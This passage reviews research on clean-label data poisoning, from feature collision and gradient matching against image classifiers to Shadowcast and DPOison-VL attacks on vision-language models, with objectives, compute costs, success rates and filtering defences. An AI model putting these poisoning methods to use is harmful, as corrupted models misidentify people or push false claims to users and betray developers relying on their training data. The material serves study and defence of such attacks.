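The method was also fast enough to use on ImageNet, which has more than one million pictures. Changing pixel values in 0.05% of them by at most eight levels made a ResNet-18 mislabel the target as intended 80% of the time. Making the poisons took less than four hours on a graphics processor, while Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would have needed over 500 days.

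Success still varies widely between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu and colleagues used gradient matching to attack 100 photographs of airplanes, trying each of the nine wrong labels for every photograph. The average success rate was 79%. Of the 900 attacks, 59% worked on all eight trained networks, while 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

The older objectives are still used as test cases alongside gradient matching. *SAGE* (2026), a defence that cleans training data, uses feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching as its three representative attacks. *DPOison-VL* applies gradient matching to the preference training of VLMs.

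### The benchmark and the hard limit on pixel changes

The original papers are hard to compare because their conditions differed so much. For instance, Zhu and colleagues compared Convex Polytope under a hard pixel limit with feature collision under a soft penalty. In their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues first repeated each attack under roughly its original conditions, where Convex Polytope succeeded in 88% of trials, about as often as feature collision. They then changed one condition at a time.

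Which attack looked stronger depended on the test setup. Under a perturbation limit of 8/255, Convex Polytope succeeded in 80% of trials, while feature collision nearly always failed. When the network was pretrained on a different set of images, Convex Polytope succeeded in 100% of trials and feature collision in 16%. But when the network was pretrained with a more common optimiser and with random crops and flips, Convex Polytope fell below 20%, while feature collision still worked about half the time.

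The size of the training set affected how often the attacks succeeded, even when the poisoned share stayed at 1%. Convex Polytope succeeded every time with 5 poisons among 500 pictures, but only 26% of the time with 500 among 50,000. The collision attack's success rate rose from 46% to 78% over the same increase. The percentage of poisoned data is therefore of little use for judging an attack unless the paper also gives the number of pictures.

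For the benchmark itself, every attack gets the same randomly chosen targets and base images and the same limit of 8/255. These are the results when the attacker knows the network's architecture, except that the from-scratch rates for CIFAR-10 are averages over one known and two unknown architectures:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, frozen features | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, frozen features | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
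|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 1.3% | 49% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 0.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 2.3% | 100% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | 26% | not tested | 32% |

Bullseye Polytope's lead in the last column is uncertain because it is based on 25 trials per attack. The 26% for gradient matching also covers a wide range, from 45% on ResNet-18, the architecture used to make the poisons, to 8% on VGG11.

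With frozen features and an unknown architecture, none of the attacks in the table had a success rate above 11%. Those poisons were made using a single substitute network. When Schwarzschild and colleagues used several architectures and 250 poisons on CIFAR-10, simple collision succeeded 69% of the time on unknown networks and Convex Polytope 37%. Surrounding the target therefore did not always give the advantage that Zhu and colleagues had found.

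The benchmark also replaced the original collision objective's soft penalty on pixel changes with a hard limit. With a soft penalty, the search accepts a large pixel change whenever it brings the features much closer to the target's. Difficult image pairs can therefore produce badly damaged poisons that still count as successes. Under a hard limit, attacks on the same pairs would be more likely to fail. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, also prefer the hard limit because the penalty does not guarantee that a poison still matches its label.

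A hard limit on the perturbation can also be too loose. Zhu and colleagues allowed changes of up to 25.5 brightness levels, and at that limit Convex Polytope produced an airplane image that Schwarzschild and colleagues call extremely noisy. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead used a limit of 8 levels (8/255), which they took from research on attacks that alter a model's input after training.

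## Making an altered image that still matches its caption

An attacker who poisons a classifier only has to alter the images, since the labels come from a fixed list, but a VLM trains on sentences, which the attacker also has to write. Xu and colleagues therefore make each Shadowcast poison by writing a truthful text and altering the image. In their junk-food task, the base images show healthy food and the target images show hamburgers, often with fries.

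### Label attacks and persuasion attacks

Xu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack by their destination concept. In a label attack, the destination concept is the name of a category, and the poisoned model makes mistakes that an image classifier could also make. For example, it identifies Donald Trump as Joe Biden, or a car's check-engine light as a low-fuel warning.

In a persuasion attack, the destination concept is a claim that the model can support with reasons. In addition to the junk-food task, one example has the model describe playing video games as good for children's physical health. Xu and colleagues consider these attacks especially insidious because the answers can gradually change what people believe. A paragraph about protein and vitamins is harder to dismiss than a wrong name, which anyone who knows the two politicians will notice.

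The attacker needs pictures of both concepts, which are easy to get. Xu and colleagues collected more than 500 per concept from Google's image search and kept about 200 suitable ones per concept for making poisons. They set aside another 200 pictures of each original concept for testing. Their search terms for junk food were "hamburger" and "hamburger and fries", so the experiment covers only part of that concept.

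### Writing the caption

The caption has to match the picture and also state the destination concept clearly. Xu and colleagues handle these requirements in two steps. They first ask LLaVA-1.5 to "describe the image in details", which for the bowl of avocados, tomatoes and zucchini produces an ordinary description of the food and the table. They then instruct GPT-3.5-turbo to rewrite the description so that it mentions "healthy food", explains why the food is healthy and, where appropriate, points out its protein, amino acids, vitamins, fibre and minerals.

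The finished caption still lists the vegetables, the wooden table, a cup and a bottle, but it now calls the meal healthy and gives nutritional reasons. A reviewer can check the objects against the picture but not the nutritional claims, though these agree with what most people know about vegetables.

The second step matters because a caption can be true and still teach the model very little. Suppose the attacker stopped at "a meal on a wooden table with a cup and a bottle". This caption fits the salad, but it also fits many photographs of hamburgers. During training, the model receives hamburger-like features and must predict these words. If it already gives "table" a probability of 0.9, the loss for that word is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. The word "healthy" might have a probability of only 0.02, for a loss of about 3.9.

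Training raises the model's score for each word in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the word's current probability. In this example, 1 − p is 0.98 for "healthy" and 0.1 for "table", so almost everything the model learns comes from "healthy". A precise list of vegetables would not be enough either. It might teach the model to report zucchini when it receives a hamburger's features but would not connect those features with a claim about health.

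For the label attacks, the rewriting step only has to insert a name. One base image shows Biden in a military uniform with a sword, and its caption compares him to Napoleon. The uniform and sword come from the first step, and the rewriting step adds the name.

Xu and colleagues write the caption from the unaltered photograph. If they gave LLaVA-1.5 the altered version, its encoder would produce features close to a hamburger's, so its description would probably mention one.

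### The image objective compared with the classifier attack

With x_d for the picture of healthy food, x_o for the picture of junk food and x_p for the poison, Xu and colleagues solve

minimise ‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖₂ subject to ‖x_p − x_d‖∞ ≤ ε

The objective that Shafahi and colleagues used for classifiers was ‖f(x) − f(t)‖₂² + β ‖x − b‖₂², and its parts correspond as follows:

| Part of the objective | Classifier attack of 2018 | Shadowcast |
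|---|---|---|
| Features | f(x), the input to the classifier's final layer | F(x), the output of the VLM's vision encoder |
| Image to imitate | t, the one picture that the classifier should mislabel | x_o, any picture of the original concept |
| Image to alter | b, a picture from the base category | x_d, a picture of the destination concept |
| Feature distance | squared | not squared |
| Limit on visible change | a penalty, weighted by β | a fixed limit, ε, on every pixel value |

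Squaring the distance makes no practical difference. The same image minimizes both the squared and unsquared distances, and their gradients have the same signs, which are all PGD uses for its steps.

The fixed limit matters more. It rules out the badly damaged images that a penalty can produce, but it does not penalize changes within that limit, so the search can alter every pixel by the maximum amount allowed.

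Xu and colleagues run PGD for 2,000 steps within their budget of 8/255, halving the step size after the first 1,000. This takes an average of 86 seconds per image on an NVIDIA A4000, a workstation graphics card. At that rate, one card makes 50 poisons in about 72 minutes and 200 in under five hours. Several cards can share the work because each poison involves only its own pair of images, unlike the polytope attacks on classifiers, which have to adjust all their poisons together.

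The attacker can also prepare for later processing of the image. At each step of the search, Xu and colleagues can randomly resize and crop the current version, or apply an approximation of JPEG compression, before they calculate its features. This favours changes that still work after such processing.

### From one image to a whole concept

Most of the classifier attacks targeted one chosen picture or several views of one object, but Xu and colleagues want the model to misdescribe photographs of hamburgers in general, including ones they never used to make a poison.

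They do this by randomly matching various pictures of healthy food with various pictures of hamburgers, making 200 to 300 poisons for each task. A bowl of salad may imitate a hamburger on a plate, while a platter of fruit imitates one in its wrapper. The poisons' features are then spread across the part of feature space where hamburger pictures lie, and all the captions call the food healthy. If every poison imitated the same photograph, the model could learn an association with that photograph's background or lighting. Random pairing makes this less likely because the target images mainly have their subject in common.

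With random pairing, the attacker also does not look for images that are easy to collide. Some base images will get closer to their targets than others within the same budget. Xu and colleagues run the same number of steps for every pair.

Zhu and colleagues proved when a classifier's linear final layer must mislabel the target. A VLM has a connector and a language model with billions of weights in place of that layer. No similar proof covers them, so the only way to find out whether a model applies the caption to new pictures is to train it on the poisons.

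### Which features have to match

Xu and colleagues define F only as the VLM's vision encoder. CLIP's encoder, however, produces both a summary vector, called the class token, and the patch vectors that LLaVA uses. An attacker who made the two images' class tokens equal could still leave the altered image with patch vectors that represent salad.

Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, compared attacking the summary vector with attacking the patch vectors in evasion attacks, which push a picture's features away from their original values. They derive that, for a picture with n patches, attacking the summary vector changes the patch vectors by at most about 3/√n times as much as it changes the summary vector. This ratio is about 0.19 for 256 patches and would be 0.125 for LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches. The exact values depend on simplifying assumptions, but Mei and colleagues also measured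 much smaller changes in the patch vectors when they attacked the summary vector. A collision attack pulls features towards a target instead of pushing them away, but the language model receives the patch vectors in both cases, so the collision has to occur in those vectors.

For LLaVA-1.5, the distance to minimise is then a sum over 576 positions:

‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖₂² = Σᵢ ‖Fᵢ(x_p) − Fᵢ(x_o)‖₂²

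The vector for each position in the salad photograph has to resemble the vector for the same position in the hamburger photograph. The attacker has to match 589,824 feature values by adjusting only 338,688 pixel values, each within a narrow range. An exact match is therefore generally impossible, so the attack depends on a close match being good enough.

An attacker also has to match the features from whichever CLIP layer the connector reads, which may not be the last. Liu and colleagues compared two versions of the first LLaVA model on a test of science questions. The version that used features from the layer before CLIP's last answered 90.92% correctly, and the one that used the last layer's features answered 89.96%. They suggest that the last layer's features capture more global and abstract properties of the image, while those from the layer before keep more local detail.

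*V-Attack* (2025) found that patch vectors mix detail from their own patches with the meaning of the whole picture, and it treats this as an obstacle to changing how a model perceives one object in a scene. This may be less of an obstacle for Shadowcast, whose attacker wants the whole picture to have the features of junk food.

The connector between the encoder and the language model can enlarge some feature differences and shrink others. Suppose it multiplies one feature by 10 and another by 0.1. A remaining gap of 0.1 in the first feature grows to 1, while a gap of 1 in the second shrinks to 0.1, so the larger gap becomes the smaller one by the time it reaches the language model. Mei and colleagues use cosine similarity instead of straight-line distance partly because of this problem. An attacker who had the connector could measure the distance between its outputs, but Xu and colleagues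 use only the encoder.

Some connectors combine several patch vectors into one, so two pictures could give the language model similar inputs without matching in every patch vector. MiniGPT-4 compresses the patch vectors into a small set, according to *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026). InternVL3.5 merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one, as *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes. InternVL3.5 can also cut a large picture into several parts and encode each separately, in which case the attacker has to account for the cuts.

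### What access the attacker needs

Xu and colleagues call their main setting grey-box because the attacker has the vision encoder of the model that the developer will train, but not its connector or language model. This is realistic for models built on a published encoder, but the attacker has to know which encoder that is, and VLMs use different ones. LLaVA-1.5 uses the encoder from CLIP, MiniGPT-4 uses one from EVA-CLIP, and Qwen-VL-Chat uses one from OpenCLIP. Qwen2.5-VL has its own encoder, which accepts pictures of different sizes, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026).

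In the black-box setting, the attacker makes the poisons with a different open VLM from the one being attacked. Xu and colleagues made poisons with InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, then trained LLaVA-1.5 on them. All three models have different encoders, connectors and language models. The attack was weaker overall but usually still worked. The exception was the junk-food task with MiniGPT-v2, where adding more poisons did not consistently raise the success rate.

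Feature collision requires access only to the encoder, while the attacker in *DPOison-VL* needs the weights of the whole model to calculate how it will respond to training. *DPOison-VL* also tested feature collision in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Across three tasks, with poisons making up 2% to 5% of the data, feature collision succeeded on 12.5%, 1.8% and 2.2% of the test pictures. Gradient matching with access to the whole model succeeded on 79.8%, 66.5% and 98.0%. Feature collision using only an encoder is therefore not effective for every kind of VLM training.

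The attacker must also control the text, so Shadowcast needs a developer who keeps the submitted picture and caption together. If a developer takes only the picture of the salad from the web and asks people to describe it, they might write "a bowl of vegetables on a table", without mentioning health. If the developer instead has a VLM that uses the encoder under attack write the description, the text might describe a hamburger. That text would match the picture's features and teach the model nothing false.

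Developers may also filter their data. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, tested four automatic filters on Shadowcast poisons:

| Filter | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0% | 5.2% |
| VDC | 14% | 23.4% |
| Detect-CLIP | 50% | 5.0% |
| TraceGuard | 100% | 7.4% |

CLIPScore measures how well an image and its text match, and VDC uses pretrained models to detect contradictions between them. Neither works well against poisoned pairs designed to match. VDC removed a smaller share of the poisons than of the clean examples, so deleting examples at random would have done better.

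TraceGuard compares each example with the rest of the collection. One test checks whether an example's nearest neighbours by image and its nearest neighbours by text lead to the same group of examples. Li and colleagues report that this test alone found 90% of the Shadowcast poisons. TraceGuard also looks for phrases that recur across examples, and Shadowcast's captions have to repeat their message to be effective. But it also removed 5% to 20% of the examples from collections that contained no poisons, and some attackers who knew how it worked could evade it. Poisons can therefore easily get past a developer who checks pairs one by one, though comparing the pairs with each other makes this harder.

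The number of poisons the attacker needs is less certain. Xu and colleagues added between 5 and 200 to a clean set of 3,500 detailed image descriptions, and 50, or 1.4% of the clean set, were often enough. The same share of the 158,000 examples used for the first LLaVA model would be about 2,260 poisons. This is only a rough guide, because in the classifier experiments the same share of poisons had very different effects in small and large training sets. One graphics card could make 2,260 poisons in only a little over two days, but placing that many pairs in one developer's data may be difficult.

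The choice of concepts may limit the attack more than the computing it requires. In each of the four Shadowcast tasks, the original and destination concepts are closely related: two politicians, two dashboard lights, two kinds of food and two kinds of children's activity. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested Shadowcast on substitutions between unrelated categories, with about 1% of the data poisoned. Shadowcast failed every time on both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. In the same test, an attack that blends a trigger pattern into the whole picture succeeded 70% of the time on LLaVA-1.5. *BackdoorVLM* attributes Shadowcast's failure to the distance between the concepts, since the method was made for similar ones. However, the training data also differed, with 20,000 clean examples compared with Xu and colleagues' 3,500, so the result does not isolate the effect of that distance.

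## How training carries the caption over to unaltered images

If a frozen encoder produces exactly the same features for an altered photo of a salad and an unaltered photo of a hamburger, training on the salad photo with its truthful caption has the same effect as training on the hamburger photo with that caption, which is false for the hamburger.

### A collision as a hidden false caption

Let θ stand for the weights that training changes, which may belong to the connector, the language model or both. Let t be the caption. A frozen encoder always turns a given picture x into the same features, and the picture affects the loss only through them:

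L(θ; x, t) = ℓ(θ; F(x), t)

Suppose the altered salad x_p and the hamburger x_o have identical features. Then, for every value of θ,

∇_θ ℓ(θ; F(x_p), t) = ∇_θ ℓ(θ; F(x_o), t)

Training uses an example only through this gradient, so both pairs produce the same weight update. If two training runs start from the same weights, one with the altered salad and the other with the falsely captioned hamburger, they still have the same weights after the first step. Since the equation holds for any θ, every later step is also identical, and the finished models are the same. This requires that both runs use the same order of examples and the same random numbers, and that neither crops or otherwise changes the pictures.

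The argument doesn't depend on the optimiser or the size of the language model. It also applies to LoRA, the method Xu and colleagues used, which trains small added matrices instead of all the language model's weights. The argument implies a limit on the attack, since an exact collision works as well as openly giving the same hamburger image a false caption, but no better.

The attacker wants to affect other hamburgers too. Let g(x) be the gradient of the loss for picture x with the caption t. A training step of size η on the hamburger x_o changes the loss for another picture x′ with the same caption by about

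−η g(x′) · g(x_o)

Two hamburger images with similar features usually have similar gradients for the same caption. The dot product of the gradients is then positive, so training on the first image also lowers the caption's loss on the second and makes the model more likely to give the second image that caption.

Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *DP^2-VL*, tested the reverse case. They altered photographs of a person by at most 8/255 per pixel value, which moved the features away from their original values, and then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on these photographs together with the person's name. After training on unaltered photographs, the model identified people in 94% of new pictures. After training on only altered photographs, it identified them in 2%, although the faces in the altered photographs looked the same to human viewers. This would be expected if training connects the name with the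 features and not with the visible face. When only a fifth of the photographs were altered, the rate was still 85%, because the model could learn the connection from the rest.

### What an imperfect match changes

Since an exact match is generally out of reach for LLaVA-1.5, some distance d remains between the features of the altered salad and those of the hamburger. Let K be the fastest rate at which the gradient changes as the features change. Then

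‖g(x_p) − g(x_o)‖ ≤ K d

The poison's gradient therefore keeps at least the following share of the hamburger's gradient, measured along the hamburger gradient's own direction:

1 − K d / ‖g(x_o)‖

Suppose a model has only two features, u and v, with a hamburger at (0.9, 0.1) and a salad at (0.2, 0.9). The model gives each picture a score s = −4u + 4v and converts it into a probability that the food is healthy, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The hamburger gets a probability of 0.04 and the salad 0.94. With a learning rate of 1, one training step on features (u, v) and the answer "healthy" adds (1 − p) × (u, v) to the model's two weights. The table shows how much one such step raises the hamburger's score, depending on how far the attacker has moved the salad's features towards the hamburger's.

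| Position of the training picture | Features | Probability of "healthy" before the step | Rise in the hamburger's score | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact collision | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.04 | 0.79 | 100% |
| Three quarters of the way | (0.725, 0.3) | 0.15 | 0.58 | 73% |
| Halfway | (0.55, 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Unaltered salad | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.94 | 0.02 | 2% |

The attack is weaker when the altered image's features only partly match a hamburger's. The training update then points in a somewhat different direction from the one a hamburger image would produce. It is also smaller, because the model already assigns a high probability to "healthy" for features that resemble a salad's. Training on an unaltered salad image has almost no effect on how the model describes hamburgers.

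In this example K is about 1.85, and the hamburger's gradient has a length of 0.87. A salad moved three quarters of the way to the hamburger is 0.27 away from it, so the bound guarantees at least 1 − 1.85 × 0.27 / 0.87, or 43% of the effect. The actual share is 73%. At the halfway point the bound is negative and guarantees nothing, although 38% of the effect remains. The bound can therefore show that a close match is good enough, but not that a poor one will fail.

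The differences also add up over a training run. Suppose that poisons make up a share r of every batch, and that M is the fastest rate at which the average gradient changes as the weights change. With plain gradient descent, the weights after T steps differ from those of the run with false captions by at most

r K d [(1 + ηM)ᵀ − 1] / M

For 28 steps and ηM = 0.01, the bound is about 32 ηrKd, slightly more than the sum of 28 separate errors of ηrKd. Halving the remaining feature distance halves the bound. For a real VLM, K and M are very hard to calculate, so researchers train the model on the poisons and count its wrong answers.

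### Shadowcast's results on LLaVA-1.5

In 2024, Xu and colleagues mixed between 5 and 200 poisons into 3,500 clean images paired with detailed descriptions. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on the mixture for one pass, in batches of 128. With 50 poisons, the model gets about 28 weight updates, each based on fewer than two poisons on average. They tested each model on 200 unaltered photographs set aside for its task.

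In the label attacks, an answer counted as a success if it named the destination concept and did not mention the original one. The researchers showed the model photographs of Donald Trump and asked "Who is this person?", and showed it photographs of check-engine lights and asked what the warning light meant. Thirty poisons, less than 1% of the clean set, were enough for a success rate above 60%. With 50 poisons, the model called Trump "Joe Biden" more than 95% of the time and took the check-engine light for a low-fuel warning more than 80% of the time.

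Scoring the persuasion attacks required judging each answer's meaning, since an answer can recommend a food without using the words "healthy food". Xu and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to judge whether each answer agreed with the attacker's claim, and people who checked 270 answers per task reached the same verdict 99% of the time. The poisons also changed the answers in these tasks. However, even the model trained only on clean data described playing video games as good for physical health in about half the test pictures, so a success rate of 80% on that task would mean an increase of only about 30 percentage points.

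Some of the wrong answers contain details that seem to come from the poisoned captions. After training with 100 poisons, LLaVA-1.5 called a hamburger with fries healthy and listed tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce among its ingredients, and in another answer it mentioned broccoli. This fits the derivation above, in which the model learns the salad's whole caption, including the ingredients, as a description of a hamburger. The 11 human evaluators found the poisoned model's answers coherent, but rated those about junk food as slightly less relevant to the pictures than a clean model's answers.

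The false association also carried over to new questions. The poisoned training texts are descriptions, whereas the test questions ask for a name, a meaning or a judgement about health. Xu and colleagues tried three questions per task that they had not used in fine-tuning, and the attack worked with all of them.

The model changed little outside the attacked concepts. Xu and colleagues report similar scores for clean and poisoned models on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, and on GQA, a test of reasoning about everyday scenes. A developer relying on such general benchmarks would be unlikely to notice the attack.

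The attack also survived random resizing and cropping during training, and it survived JPEG compression in three of the four tasks. Poisons made with another model usually worked too, though less well. On a second VLM, MiniGPT-v2, about 50 poisons made with that model's own encoder were enough for success rates above 50%.

All these experiments used small models and a few thousand training examples. They show that the association can form very quickly in fine-tuning of this kind, but not how many poisoned examples an attacker would need against a much larger training set.

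### Later tests of Shadowcast

*EntropyScan* (2026), which proposes a way of detecting poisoned VLMs, comes closest to repeating the original experiments. It reports results for models trained at eight poisoning rates between 0.14% and 5.71%, the same range as in the original experiments, and also found that the success rate rose with the number of poisons.

Other researchers have used Shadowcast as a baseline for backdoor attacks, which rely on a hidden trigger. In *CBV*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried to make four VLMs describe people as dogs. With 5% of the data poisoned, Shadowcast succeeded on 56% to 58% of pictures in captioning and 63% to 66% in question answering. The results hardly differed between LLaVA-1.5 and the newer Qwen2.5-VL. Five older clean-label methods, designed for image or video classifiers, had success rates of only about 5% to 15%.

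Guo and colleagues think the older methods fail because matching features in a substitute model does not transfer enough of a picture's meaning for a VLM. They group Shadowcast with attacks that alter labels because its attacker also writes the texts. This control over the text may therefore explain some of Shadowcast's advantage in their test.

Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) reported higher success rates in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*. They trained only the connector in LLaVA and in BLIP-2, an older VLM, and froze the encoder and the language model. Shadowcast succeeded on 83% to 89% of pictures in captioning, which suggests that training the connector, a small network, is enough to learn the false association.

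However, Guo and colleagues measured success on pictures that contained a trigger, and Shen and colleagues also scored the baselines in their captioning test on altered pictures, so neither result shows how often the model would misdescribe an unaltered photograph. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues did use unaltered pictures of cats. Models poisoned with a version of Shadowcast omitted the cat in 4% to 21% of cases, compared with 0% to 4% for clean models. But for this test they adapted the attack by replacing "dog" with "cat" in the training captions, which is not how Shadowcast chooses its concepts.

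*BackdoorVLM* tested substitutions between unrelated concepts and found that none succeeded. The evidence that Shadowcast changes answers about ordinary pictures therefore still comes mainly from closely related concepts and from the data that Xu and colleagues collected.

### Poisoning preference training

After instruction tuning, many developers add a stage that trains the model to prefer the better of two answers. In October 2026, Jian and Yang showed in *DPOison-VL* that altered images can poison this stage too. Each training example, called a preference pair, contains an image, a question, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻.

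The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let π be the probability that the current model gives to an answer, and π₀ the probability from a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage. DPO measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one:

m = log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)]

It then reduces the loss −log σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is fixed at 0.1 in these experiments. At the start, the two models are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, m rises to 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.63.

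One poisoned pair contains a photograph of Joe Biden with the question "Who is this person?" The chosen answer is Biden and the rejected answer is Trump, so the preference is correct. The attacker changes only the pixels, by at most 8/255, to try to make the trained model answer "Biden" for unaltered photographs of Trump. In the two other main tasks, the attacker wants the model to call red cars blue and red traffic lights green.

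Jian and Yang don't try to make the Biden photograph's features match those of a Trump photograph. They first define a margin T, the average advantage of the correct answer over the false one across a set of Trump photographs:

T = average of [ s(correct answer) − s(false answer) ]

Here s is the log-probability of an answer divided by its number of tokens, so that long answers don't score lower merely because of their length. A negative margin means the false answer scores higher on average.

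Let g_t be the gradient of this margin and g_p the gradient of the DPO loss on the poisoned pairs. A training step of size η on the poisons changes the margin by about −η g_t · g_p. The attacker wants this number to be as negative as possible, and therefore minimises

− (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖) + λ Σⱼ ‖δⱼ‖₂²

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, as in gradient matching for classifiers. In the second term, δⱼ is the pixel changes in poison j, and λ sets how strongly the search avoids large changes. After 200 search steps, Jian and Yang estimate how much each poison would reduce the margin and keep the most effective ones.

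They added the poisons to 12,283 clean preference pairs, so 2% is about 246 poisons and 5% is about 614. They attacked two sizes each of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. Larger models were not consistently safer. With 5% poisons, the attack on red cars succeeded 86.0% of the time on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 66.5% on the 2-billion-parameter version, while the traffic-light attack worked better on the smaller model.

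Jian and Yang also tried Shadowcast's junk-food task. At a 2% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded on 97.0% of test pictures with the smaller Qwen3-VL, 87.0% with the larger one and 48.5% with the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5. The models still answered correctly about most pictures of the base concepts, and their scores on VizWiz and GQA did not fall much.

The method requires the weights of a whole model, but poisons made with the smallest Qwen3-VL also raised the success rate on three other models, by 12 to 58.5 percentage points over the same preference pairs with unaltered images.

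### Why feature collision did poorly in this comparison

Jian and Yang compared several ways of poisoning the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. The table gives the share of unaltered test pictures that the model described as the attacker wanted. Poisons made up 2% of the data for the politicians and traffic lights, and 5% for the cars.

| Method | Trump as Biden | Red car as blue | Red light as green |
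|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel changes | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Feature collision | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Gradient matching, random choice of poisons | 74.2% | 59.5% | 91.8% |
| Gradient matching, best poisons | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Unaltered target pictures with swapped preferences | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

Choosing the best poisons adds only about six or seven percentage points, so it explains little of gradient matching's lead over feature collision. Jian and Yang suggest that feature collision is less effective in preference training because the meaning of an answer is more fine-grained than a classification label.

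This explanation doesn't fit Shadowcast's results well. Its captions are also detailed, full sentences, but collision succeeded more than 95% of the time when LLaVA-1.5 trained on them. The politician task in *DPOison-VL* uses image data from Shadowcast. The traffic-light task depends on a single colour, which is about as simple as a classification label, yet collision did worse on it than on the politician task.

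A collision is also equivalent to a false caption under DPO with a frozen encoder, because both the current model and its frozen copy receive the picture only as features. If an altered photograph of Biden had exactly the features of a Trump photograph, training on it would have the same effect as training on the Trump photograph with "Biden" as the preferred answer. The swapped pairs in the last row of the table are more informative because they test nearly this case, and the attack succeeded on 83.8% of the Trump photographs.

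The comparison isn't exact, because the chosen answer in a collision pair may also mention Biden's clothes or background, which differ from those in the Trump photograph. But the swapped pairs, which gave the model the target's actual features, reached a much higher rate with the same loss, model and clean data. So none of those three can by itself explain why the collision poisons reached only 12.5%.

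Differences from the Shadowcast experiments matter less for the same reason. DPO training used a peak learning rate of 0.00002, a tenth of Shadowcast's, and more than three times as much clean data. Both differences could weaken an attack, but the swapped pairs worked under these conditions. There were also about 246 poisons instead of 50.

The most likely remaining cause is a poor feature match. Qwen3-VL has a different encoder from LLaVA-1.5, and the 8/255 perturbation limit may not allow as close a match with it. The search may also have stopped too early, since Jian and Yang ran their attack for 200 steps, whereas Xu and colleagues used 2,000 for each collision. Jian and Yang don't report the remaining feature distances or state whether the encoder was frozen, so this explanation is an inference from the table. Measuring those distances and training Qwen3-VL on the same altered images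 with ordinary captions would test it directly.

Until someone does so, the low figures are weak evidence that preference training resists feature collision. But they show that an attacker can't expect Shadowcast's success rates to carry over to a newer model and a different kind of training.

### When the encoder also trains

The equivalence breaks down if training changes the encoder. Let φ be the encoder's weights and v the gradient of the loss with respect to the poison's features. The matrices J_p and J_o describe how the features of the altered salad and the hamburger respond to small changes in φ. A training step on the altered salad changes φ by −η J_pᵀ v, which moves the two sets of features by approximately

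ΔF(x_p) = −η J_p J_pᵀ v

ΔF(x_o) = −η J_o J_pᵀ v

If the two pictures have the same features before the step, the language model still receives the same update as it would from a picture of a hamburger with a false caption. But the pictures have different pixels, so J_p and J_o generally differ, and the features begin to differ too.

The altered salad's features move in a direction that makes its caption more likely. In the two-feature example, u falls and v rises, which brings the altered salad closer to the unaltered one. Suppose each changes by 0.05 per step. After seven steps, the altered salad has moved from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.55, 0.45), near the halfway point in the earlier table, where an update has only about 38% of its original effect on the hamburger.

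Training can also change how the encoder represents the hamburger. If J_o is similar to J_p, the representations of both the hamburger and the poison move towards those of the salads, and the encoder begins to represent hamburgers as healthy food. In classifiers, Shafahi and colleagues found that training on a single poison left the target's representation in place, while training on 50 poisons moved it along with theirs. But those 50 poisons contained faint overlays of the target, which Shadowcast poisons lack.

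The outcome also depends on how quickly the encoder changes. In the LLaVA-1.5 experiments, the model saw each poison only once, during about 28 updates. An encoder with a low learning rate might barely change in that time, while the language model learns the false association. A longer run gives the encoder more time to separate the pictures. Xu and colleagues froze the encoder in their LLaVA-1.5 experiments, as did Shen and colleagues, so their results don't show which effect would dominate in a VLM.

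Among current open models, the encoder changed during training in Qwen3-VL and ZAYA1-VL-8B but stayed fixed in the model from *Byte Language Models*. A poison in the original training data of a model like Qwen3-VL has to work while the encoder is changing, and the attacker doesn't have the encoder's later weights.

If someone downloads the finished model and fine-tunes it with the encoder frozen, however, the attacker is in the same position as with LLaVA-1.5. The equivalence therefore depends on whether the encoder changes while the model trains on the poisons. The encoder's earlier training affects only how closely the attacker can match its features.

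## The same method in image generators and photo protection

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion produce images from text, the reverse of what VLMs do. They also train on image-text pairs, so altered images can poison them too. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) changed photographs of dogs so slightly that people still see dogs. Generators trained on these photographs produced images of cats when prompted for a dog.

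### One altered photograph, two kinds of error

During training, an encoder turns each image into features, and the generator learns to produce features that fit the text. A decoder turns the generator's features into a picture.

Suppose an attacker takes a photograph of a dog with the caption "a photo of a dog" and alters its pixels until its features match those of a cat. An image generator trained on this pair learns to produce a cat's features from the word "dog", so it later draws a cat when asked for a dog. A VLM trained on the same pair learns the reverse mapping, from a cat's features to the word "dog", so it later calls an unaltered cat a dog.

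The meaning of "destination concept" also differs between the two papers. Shan and colleagues use it for the cat, which the poisoned generator will draw. Shadowcast uses it for what the base images and captions show, which here would be the dog.

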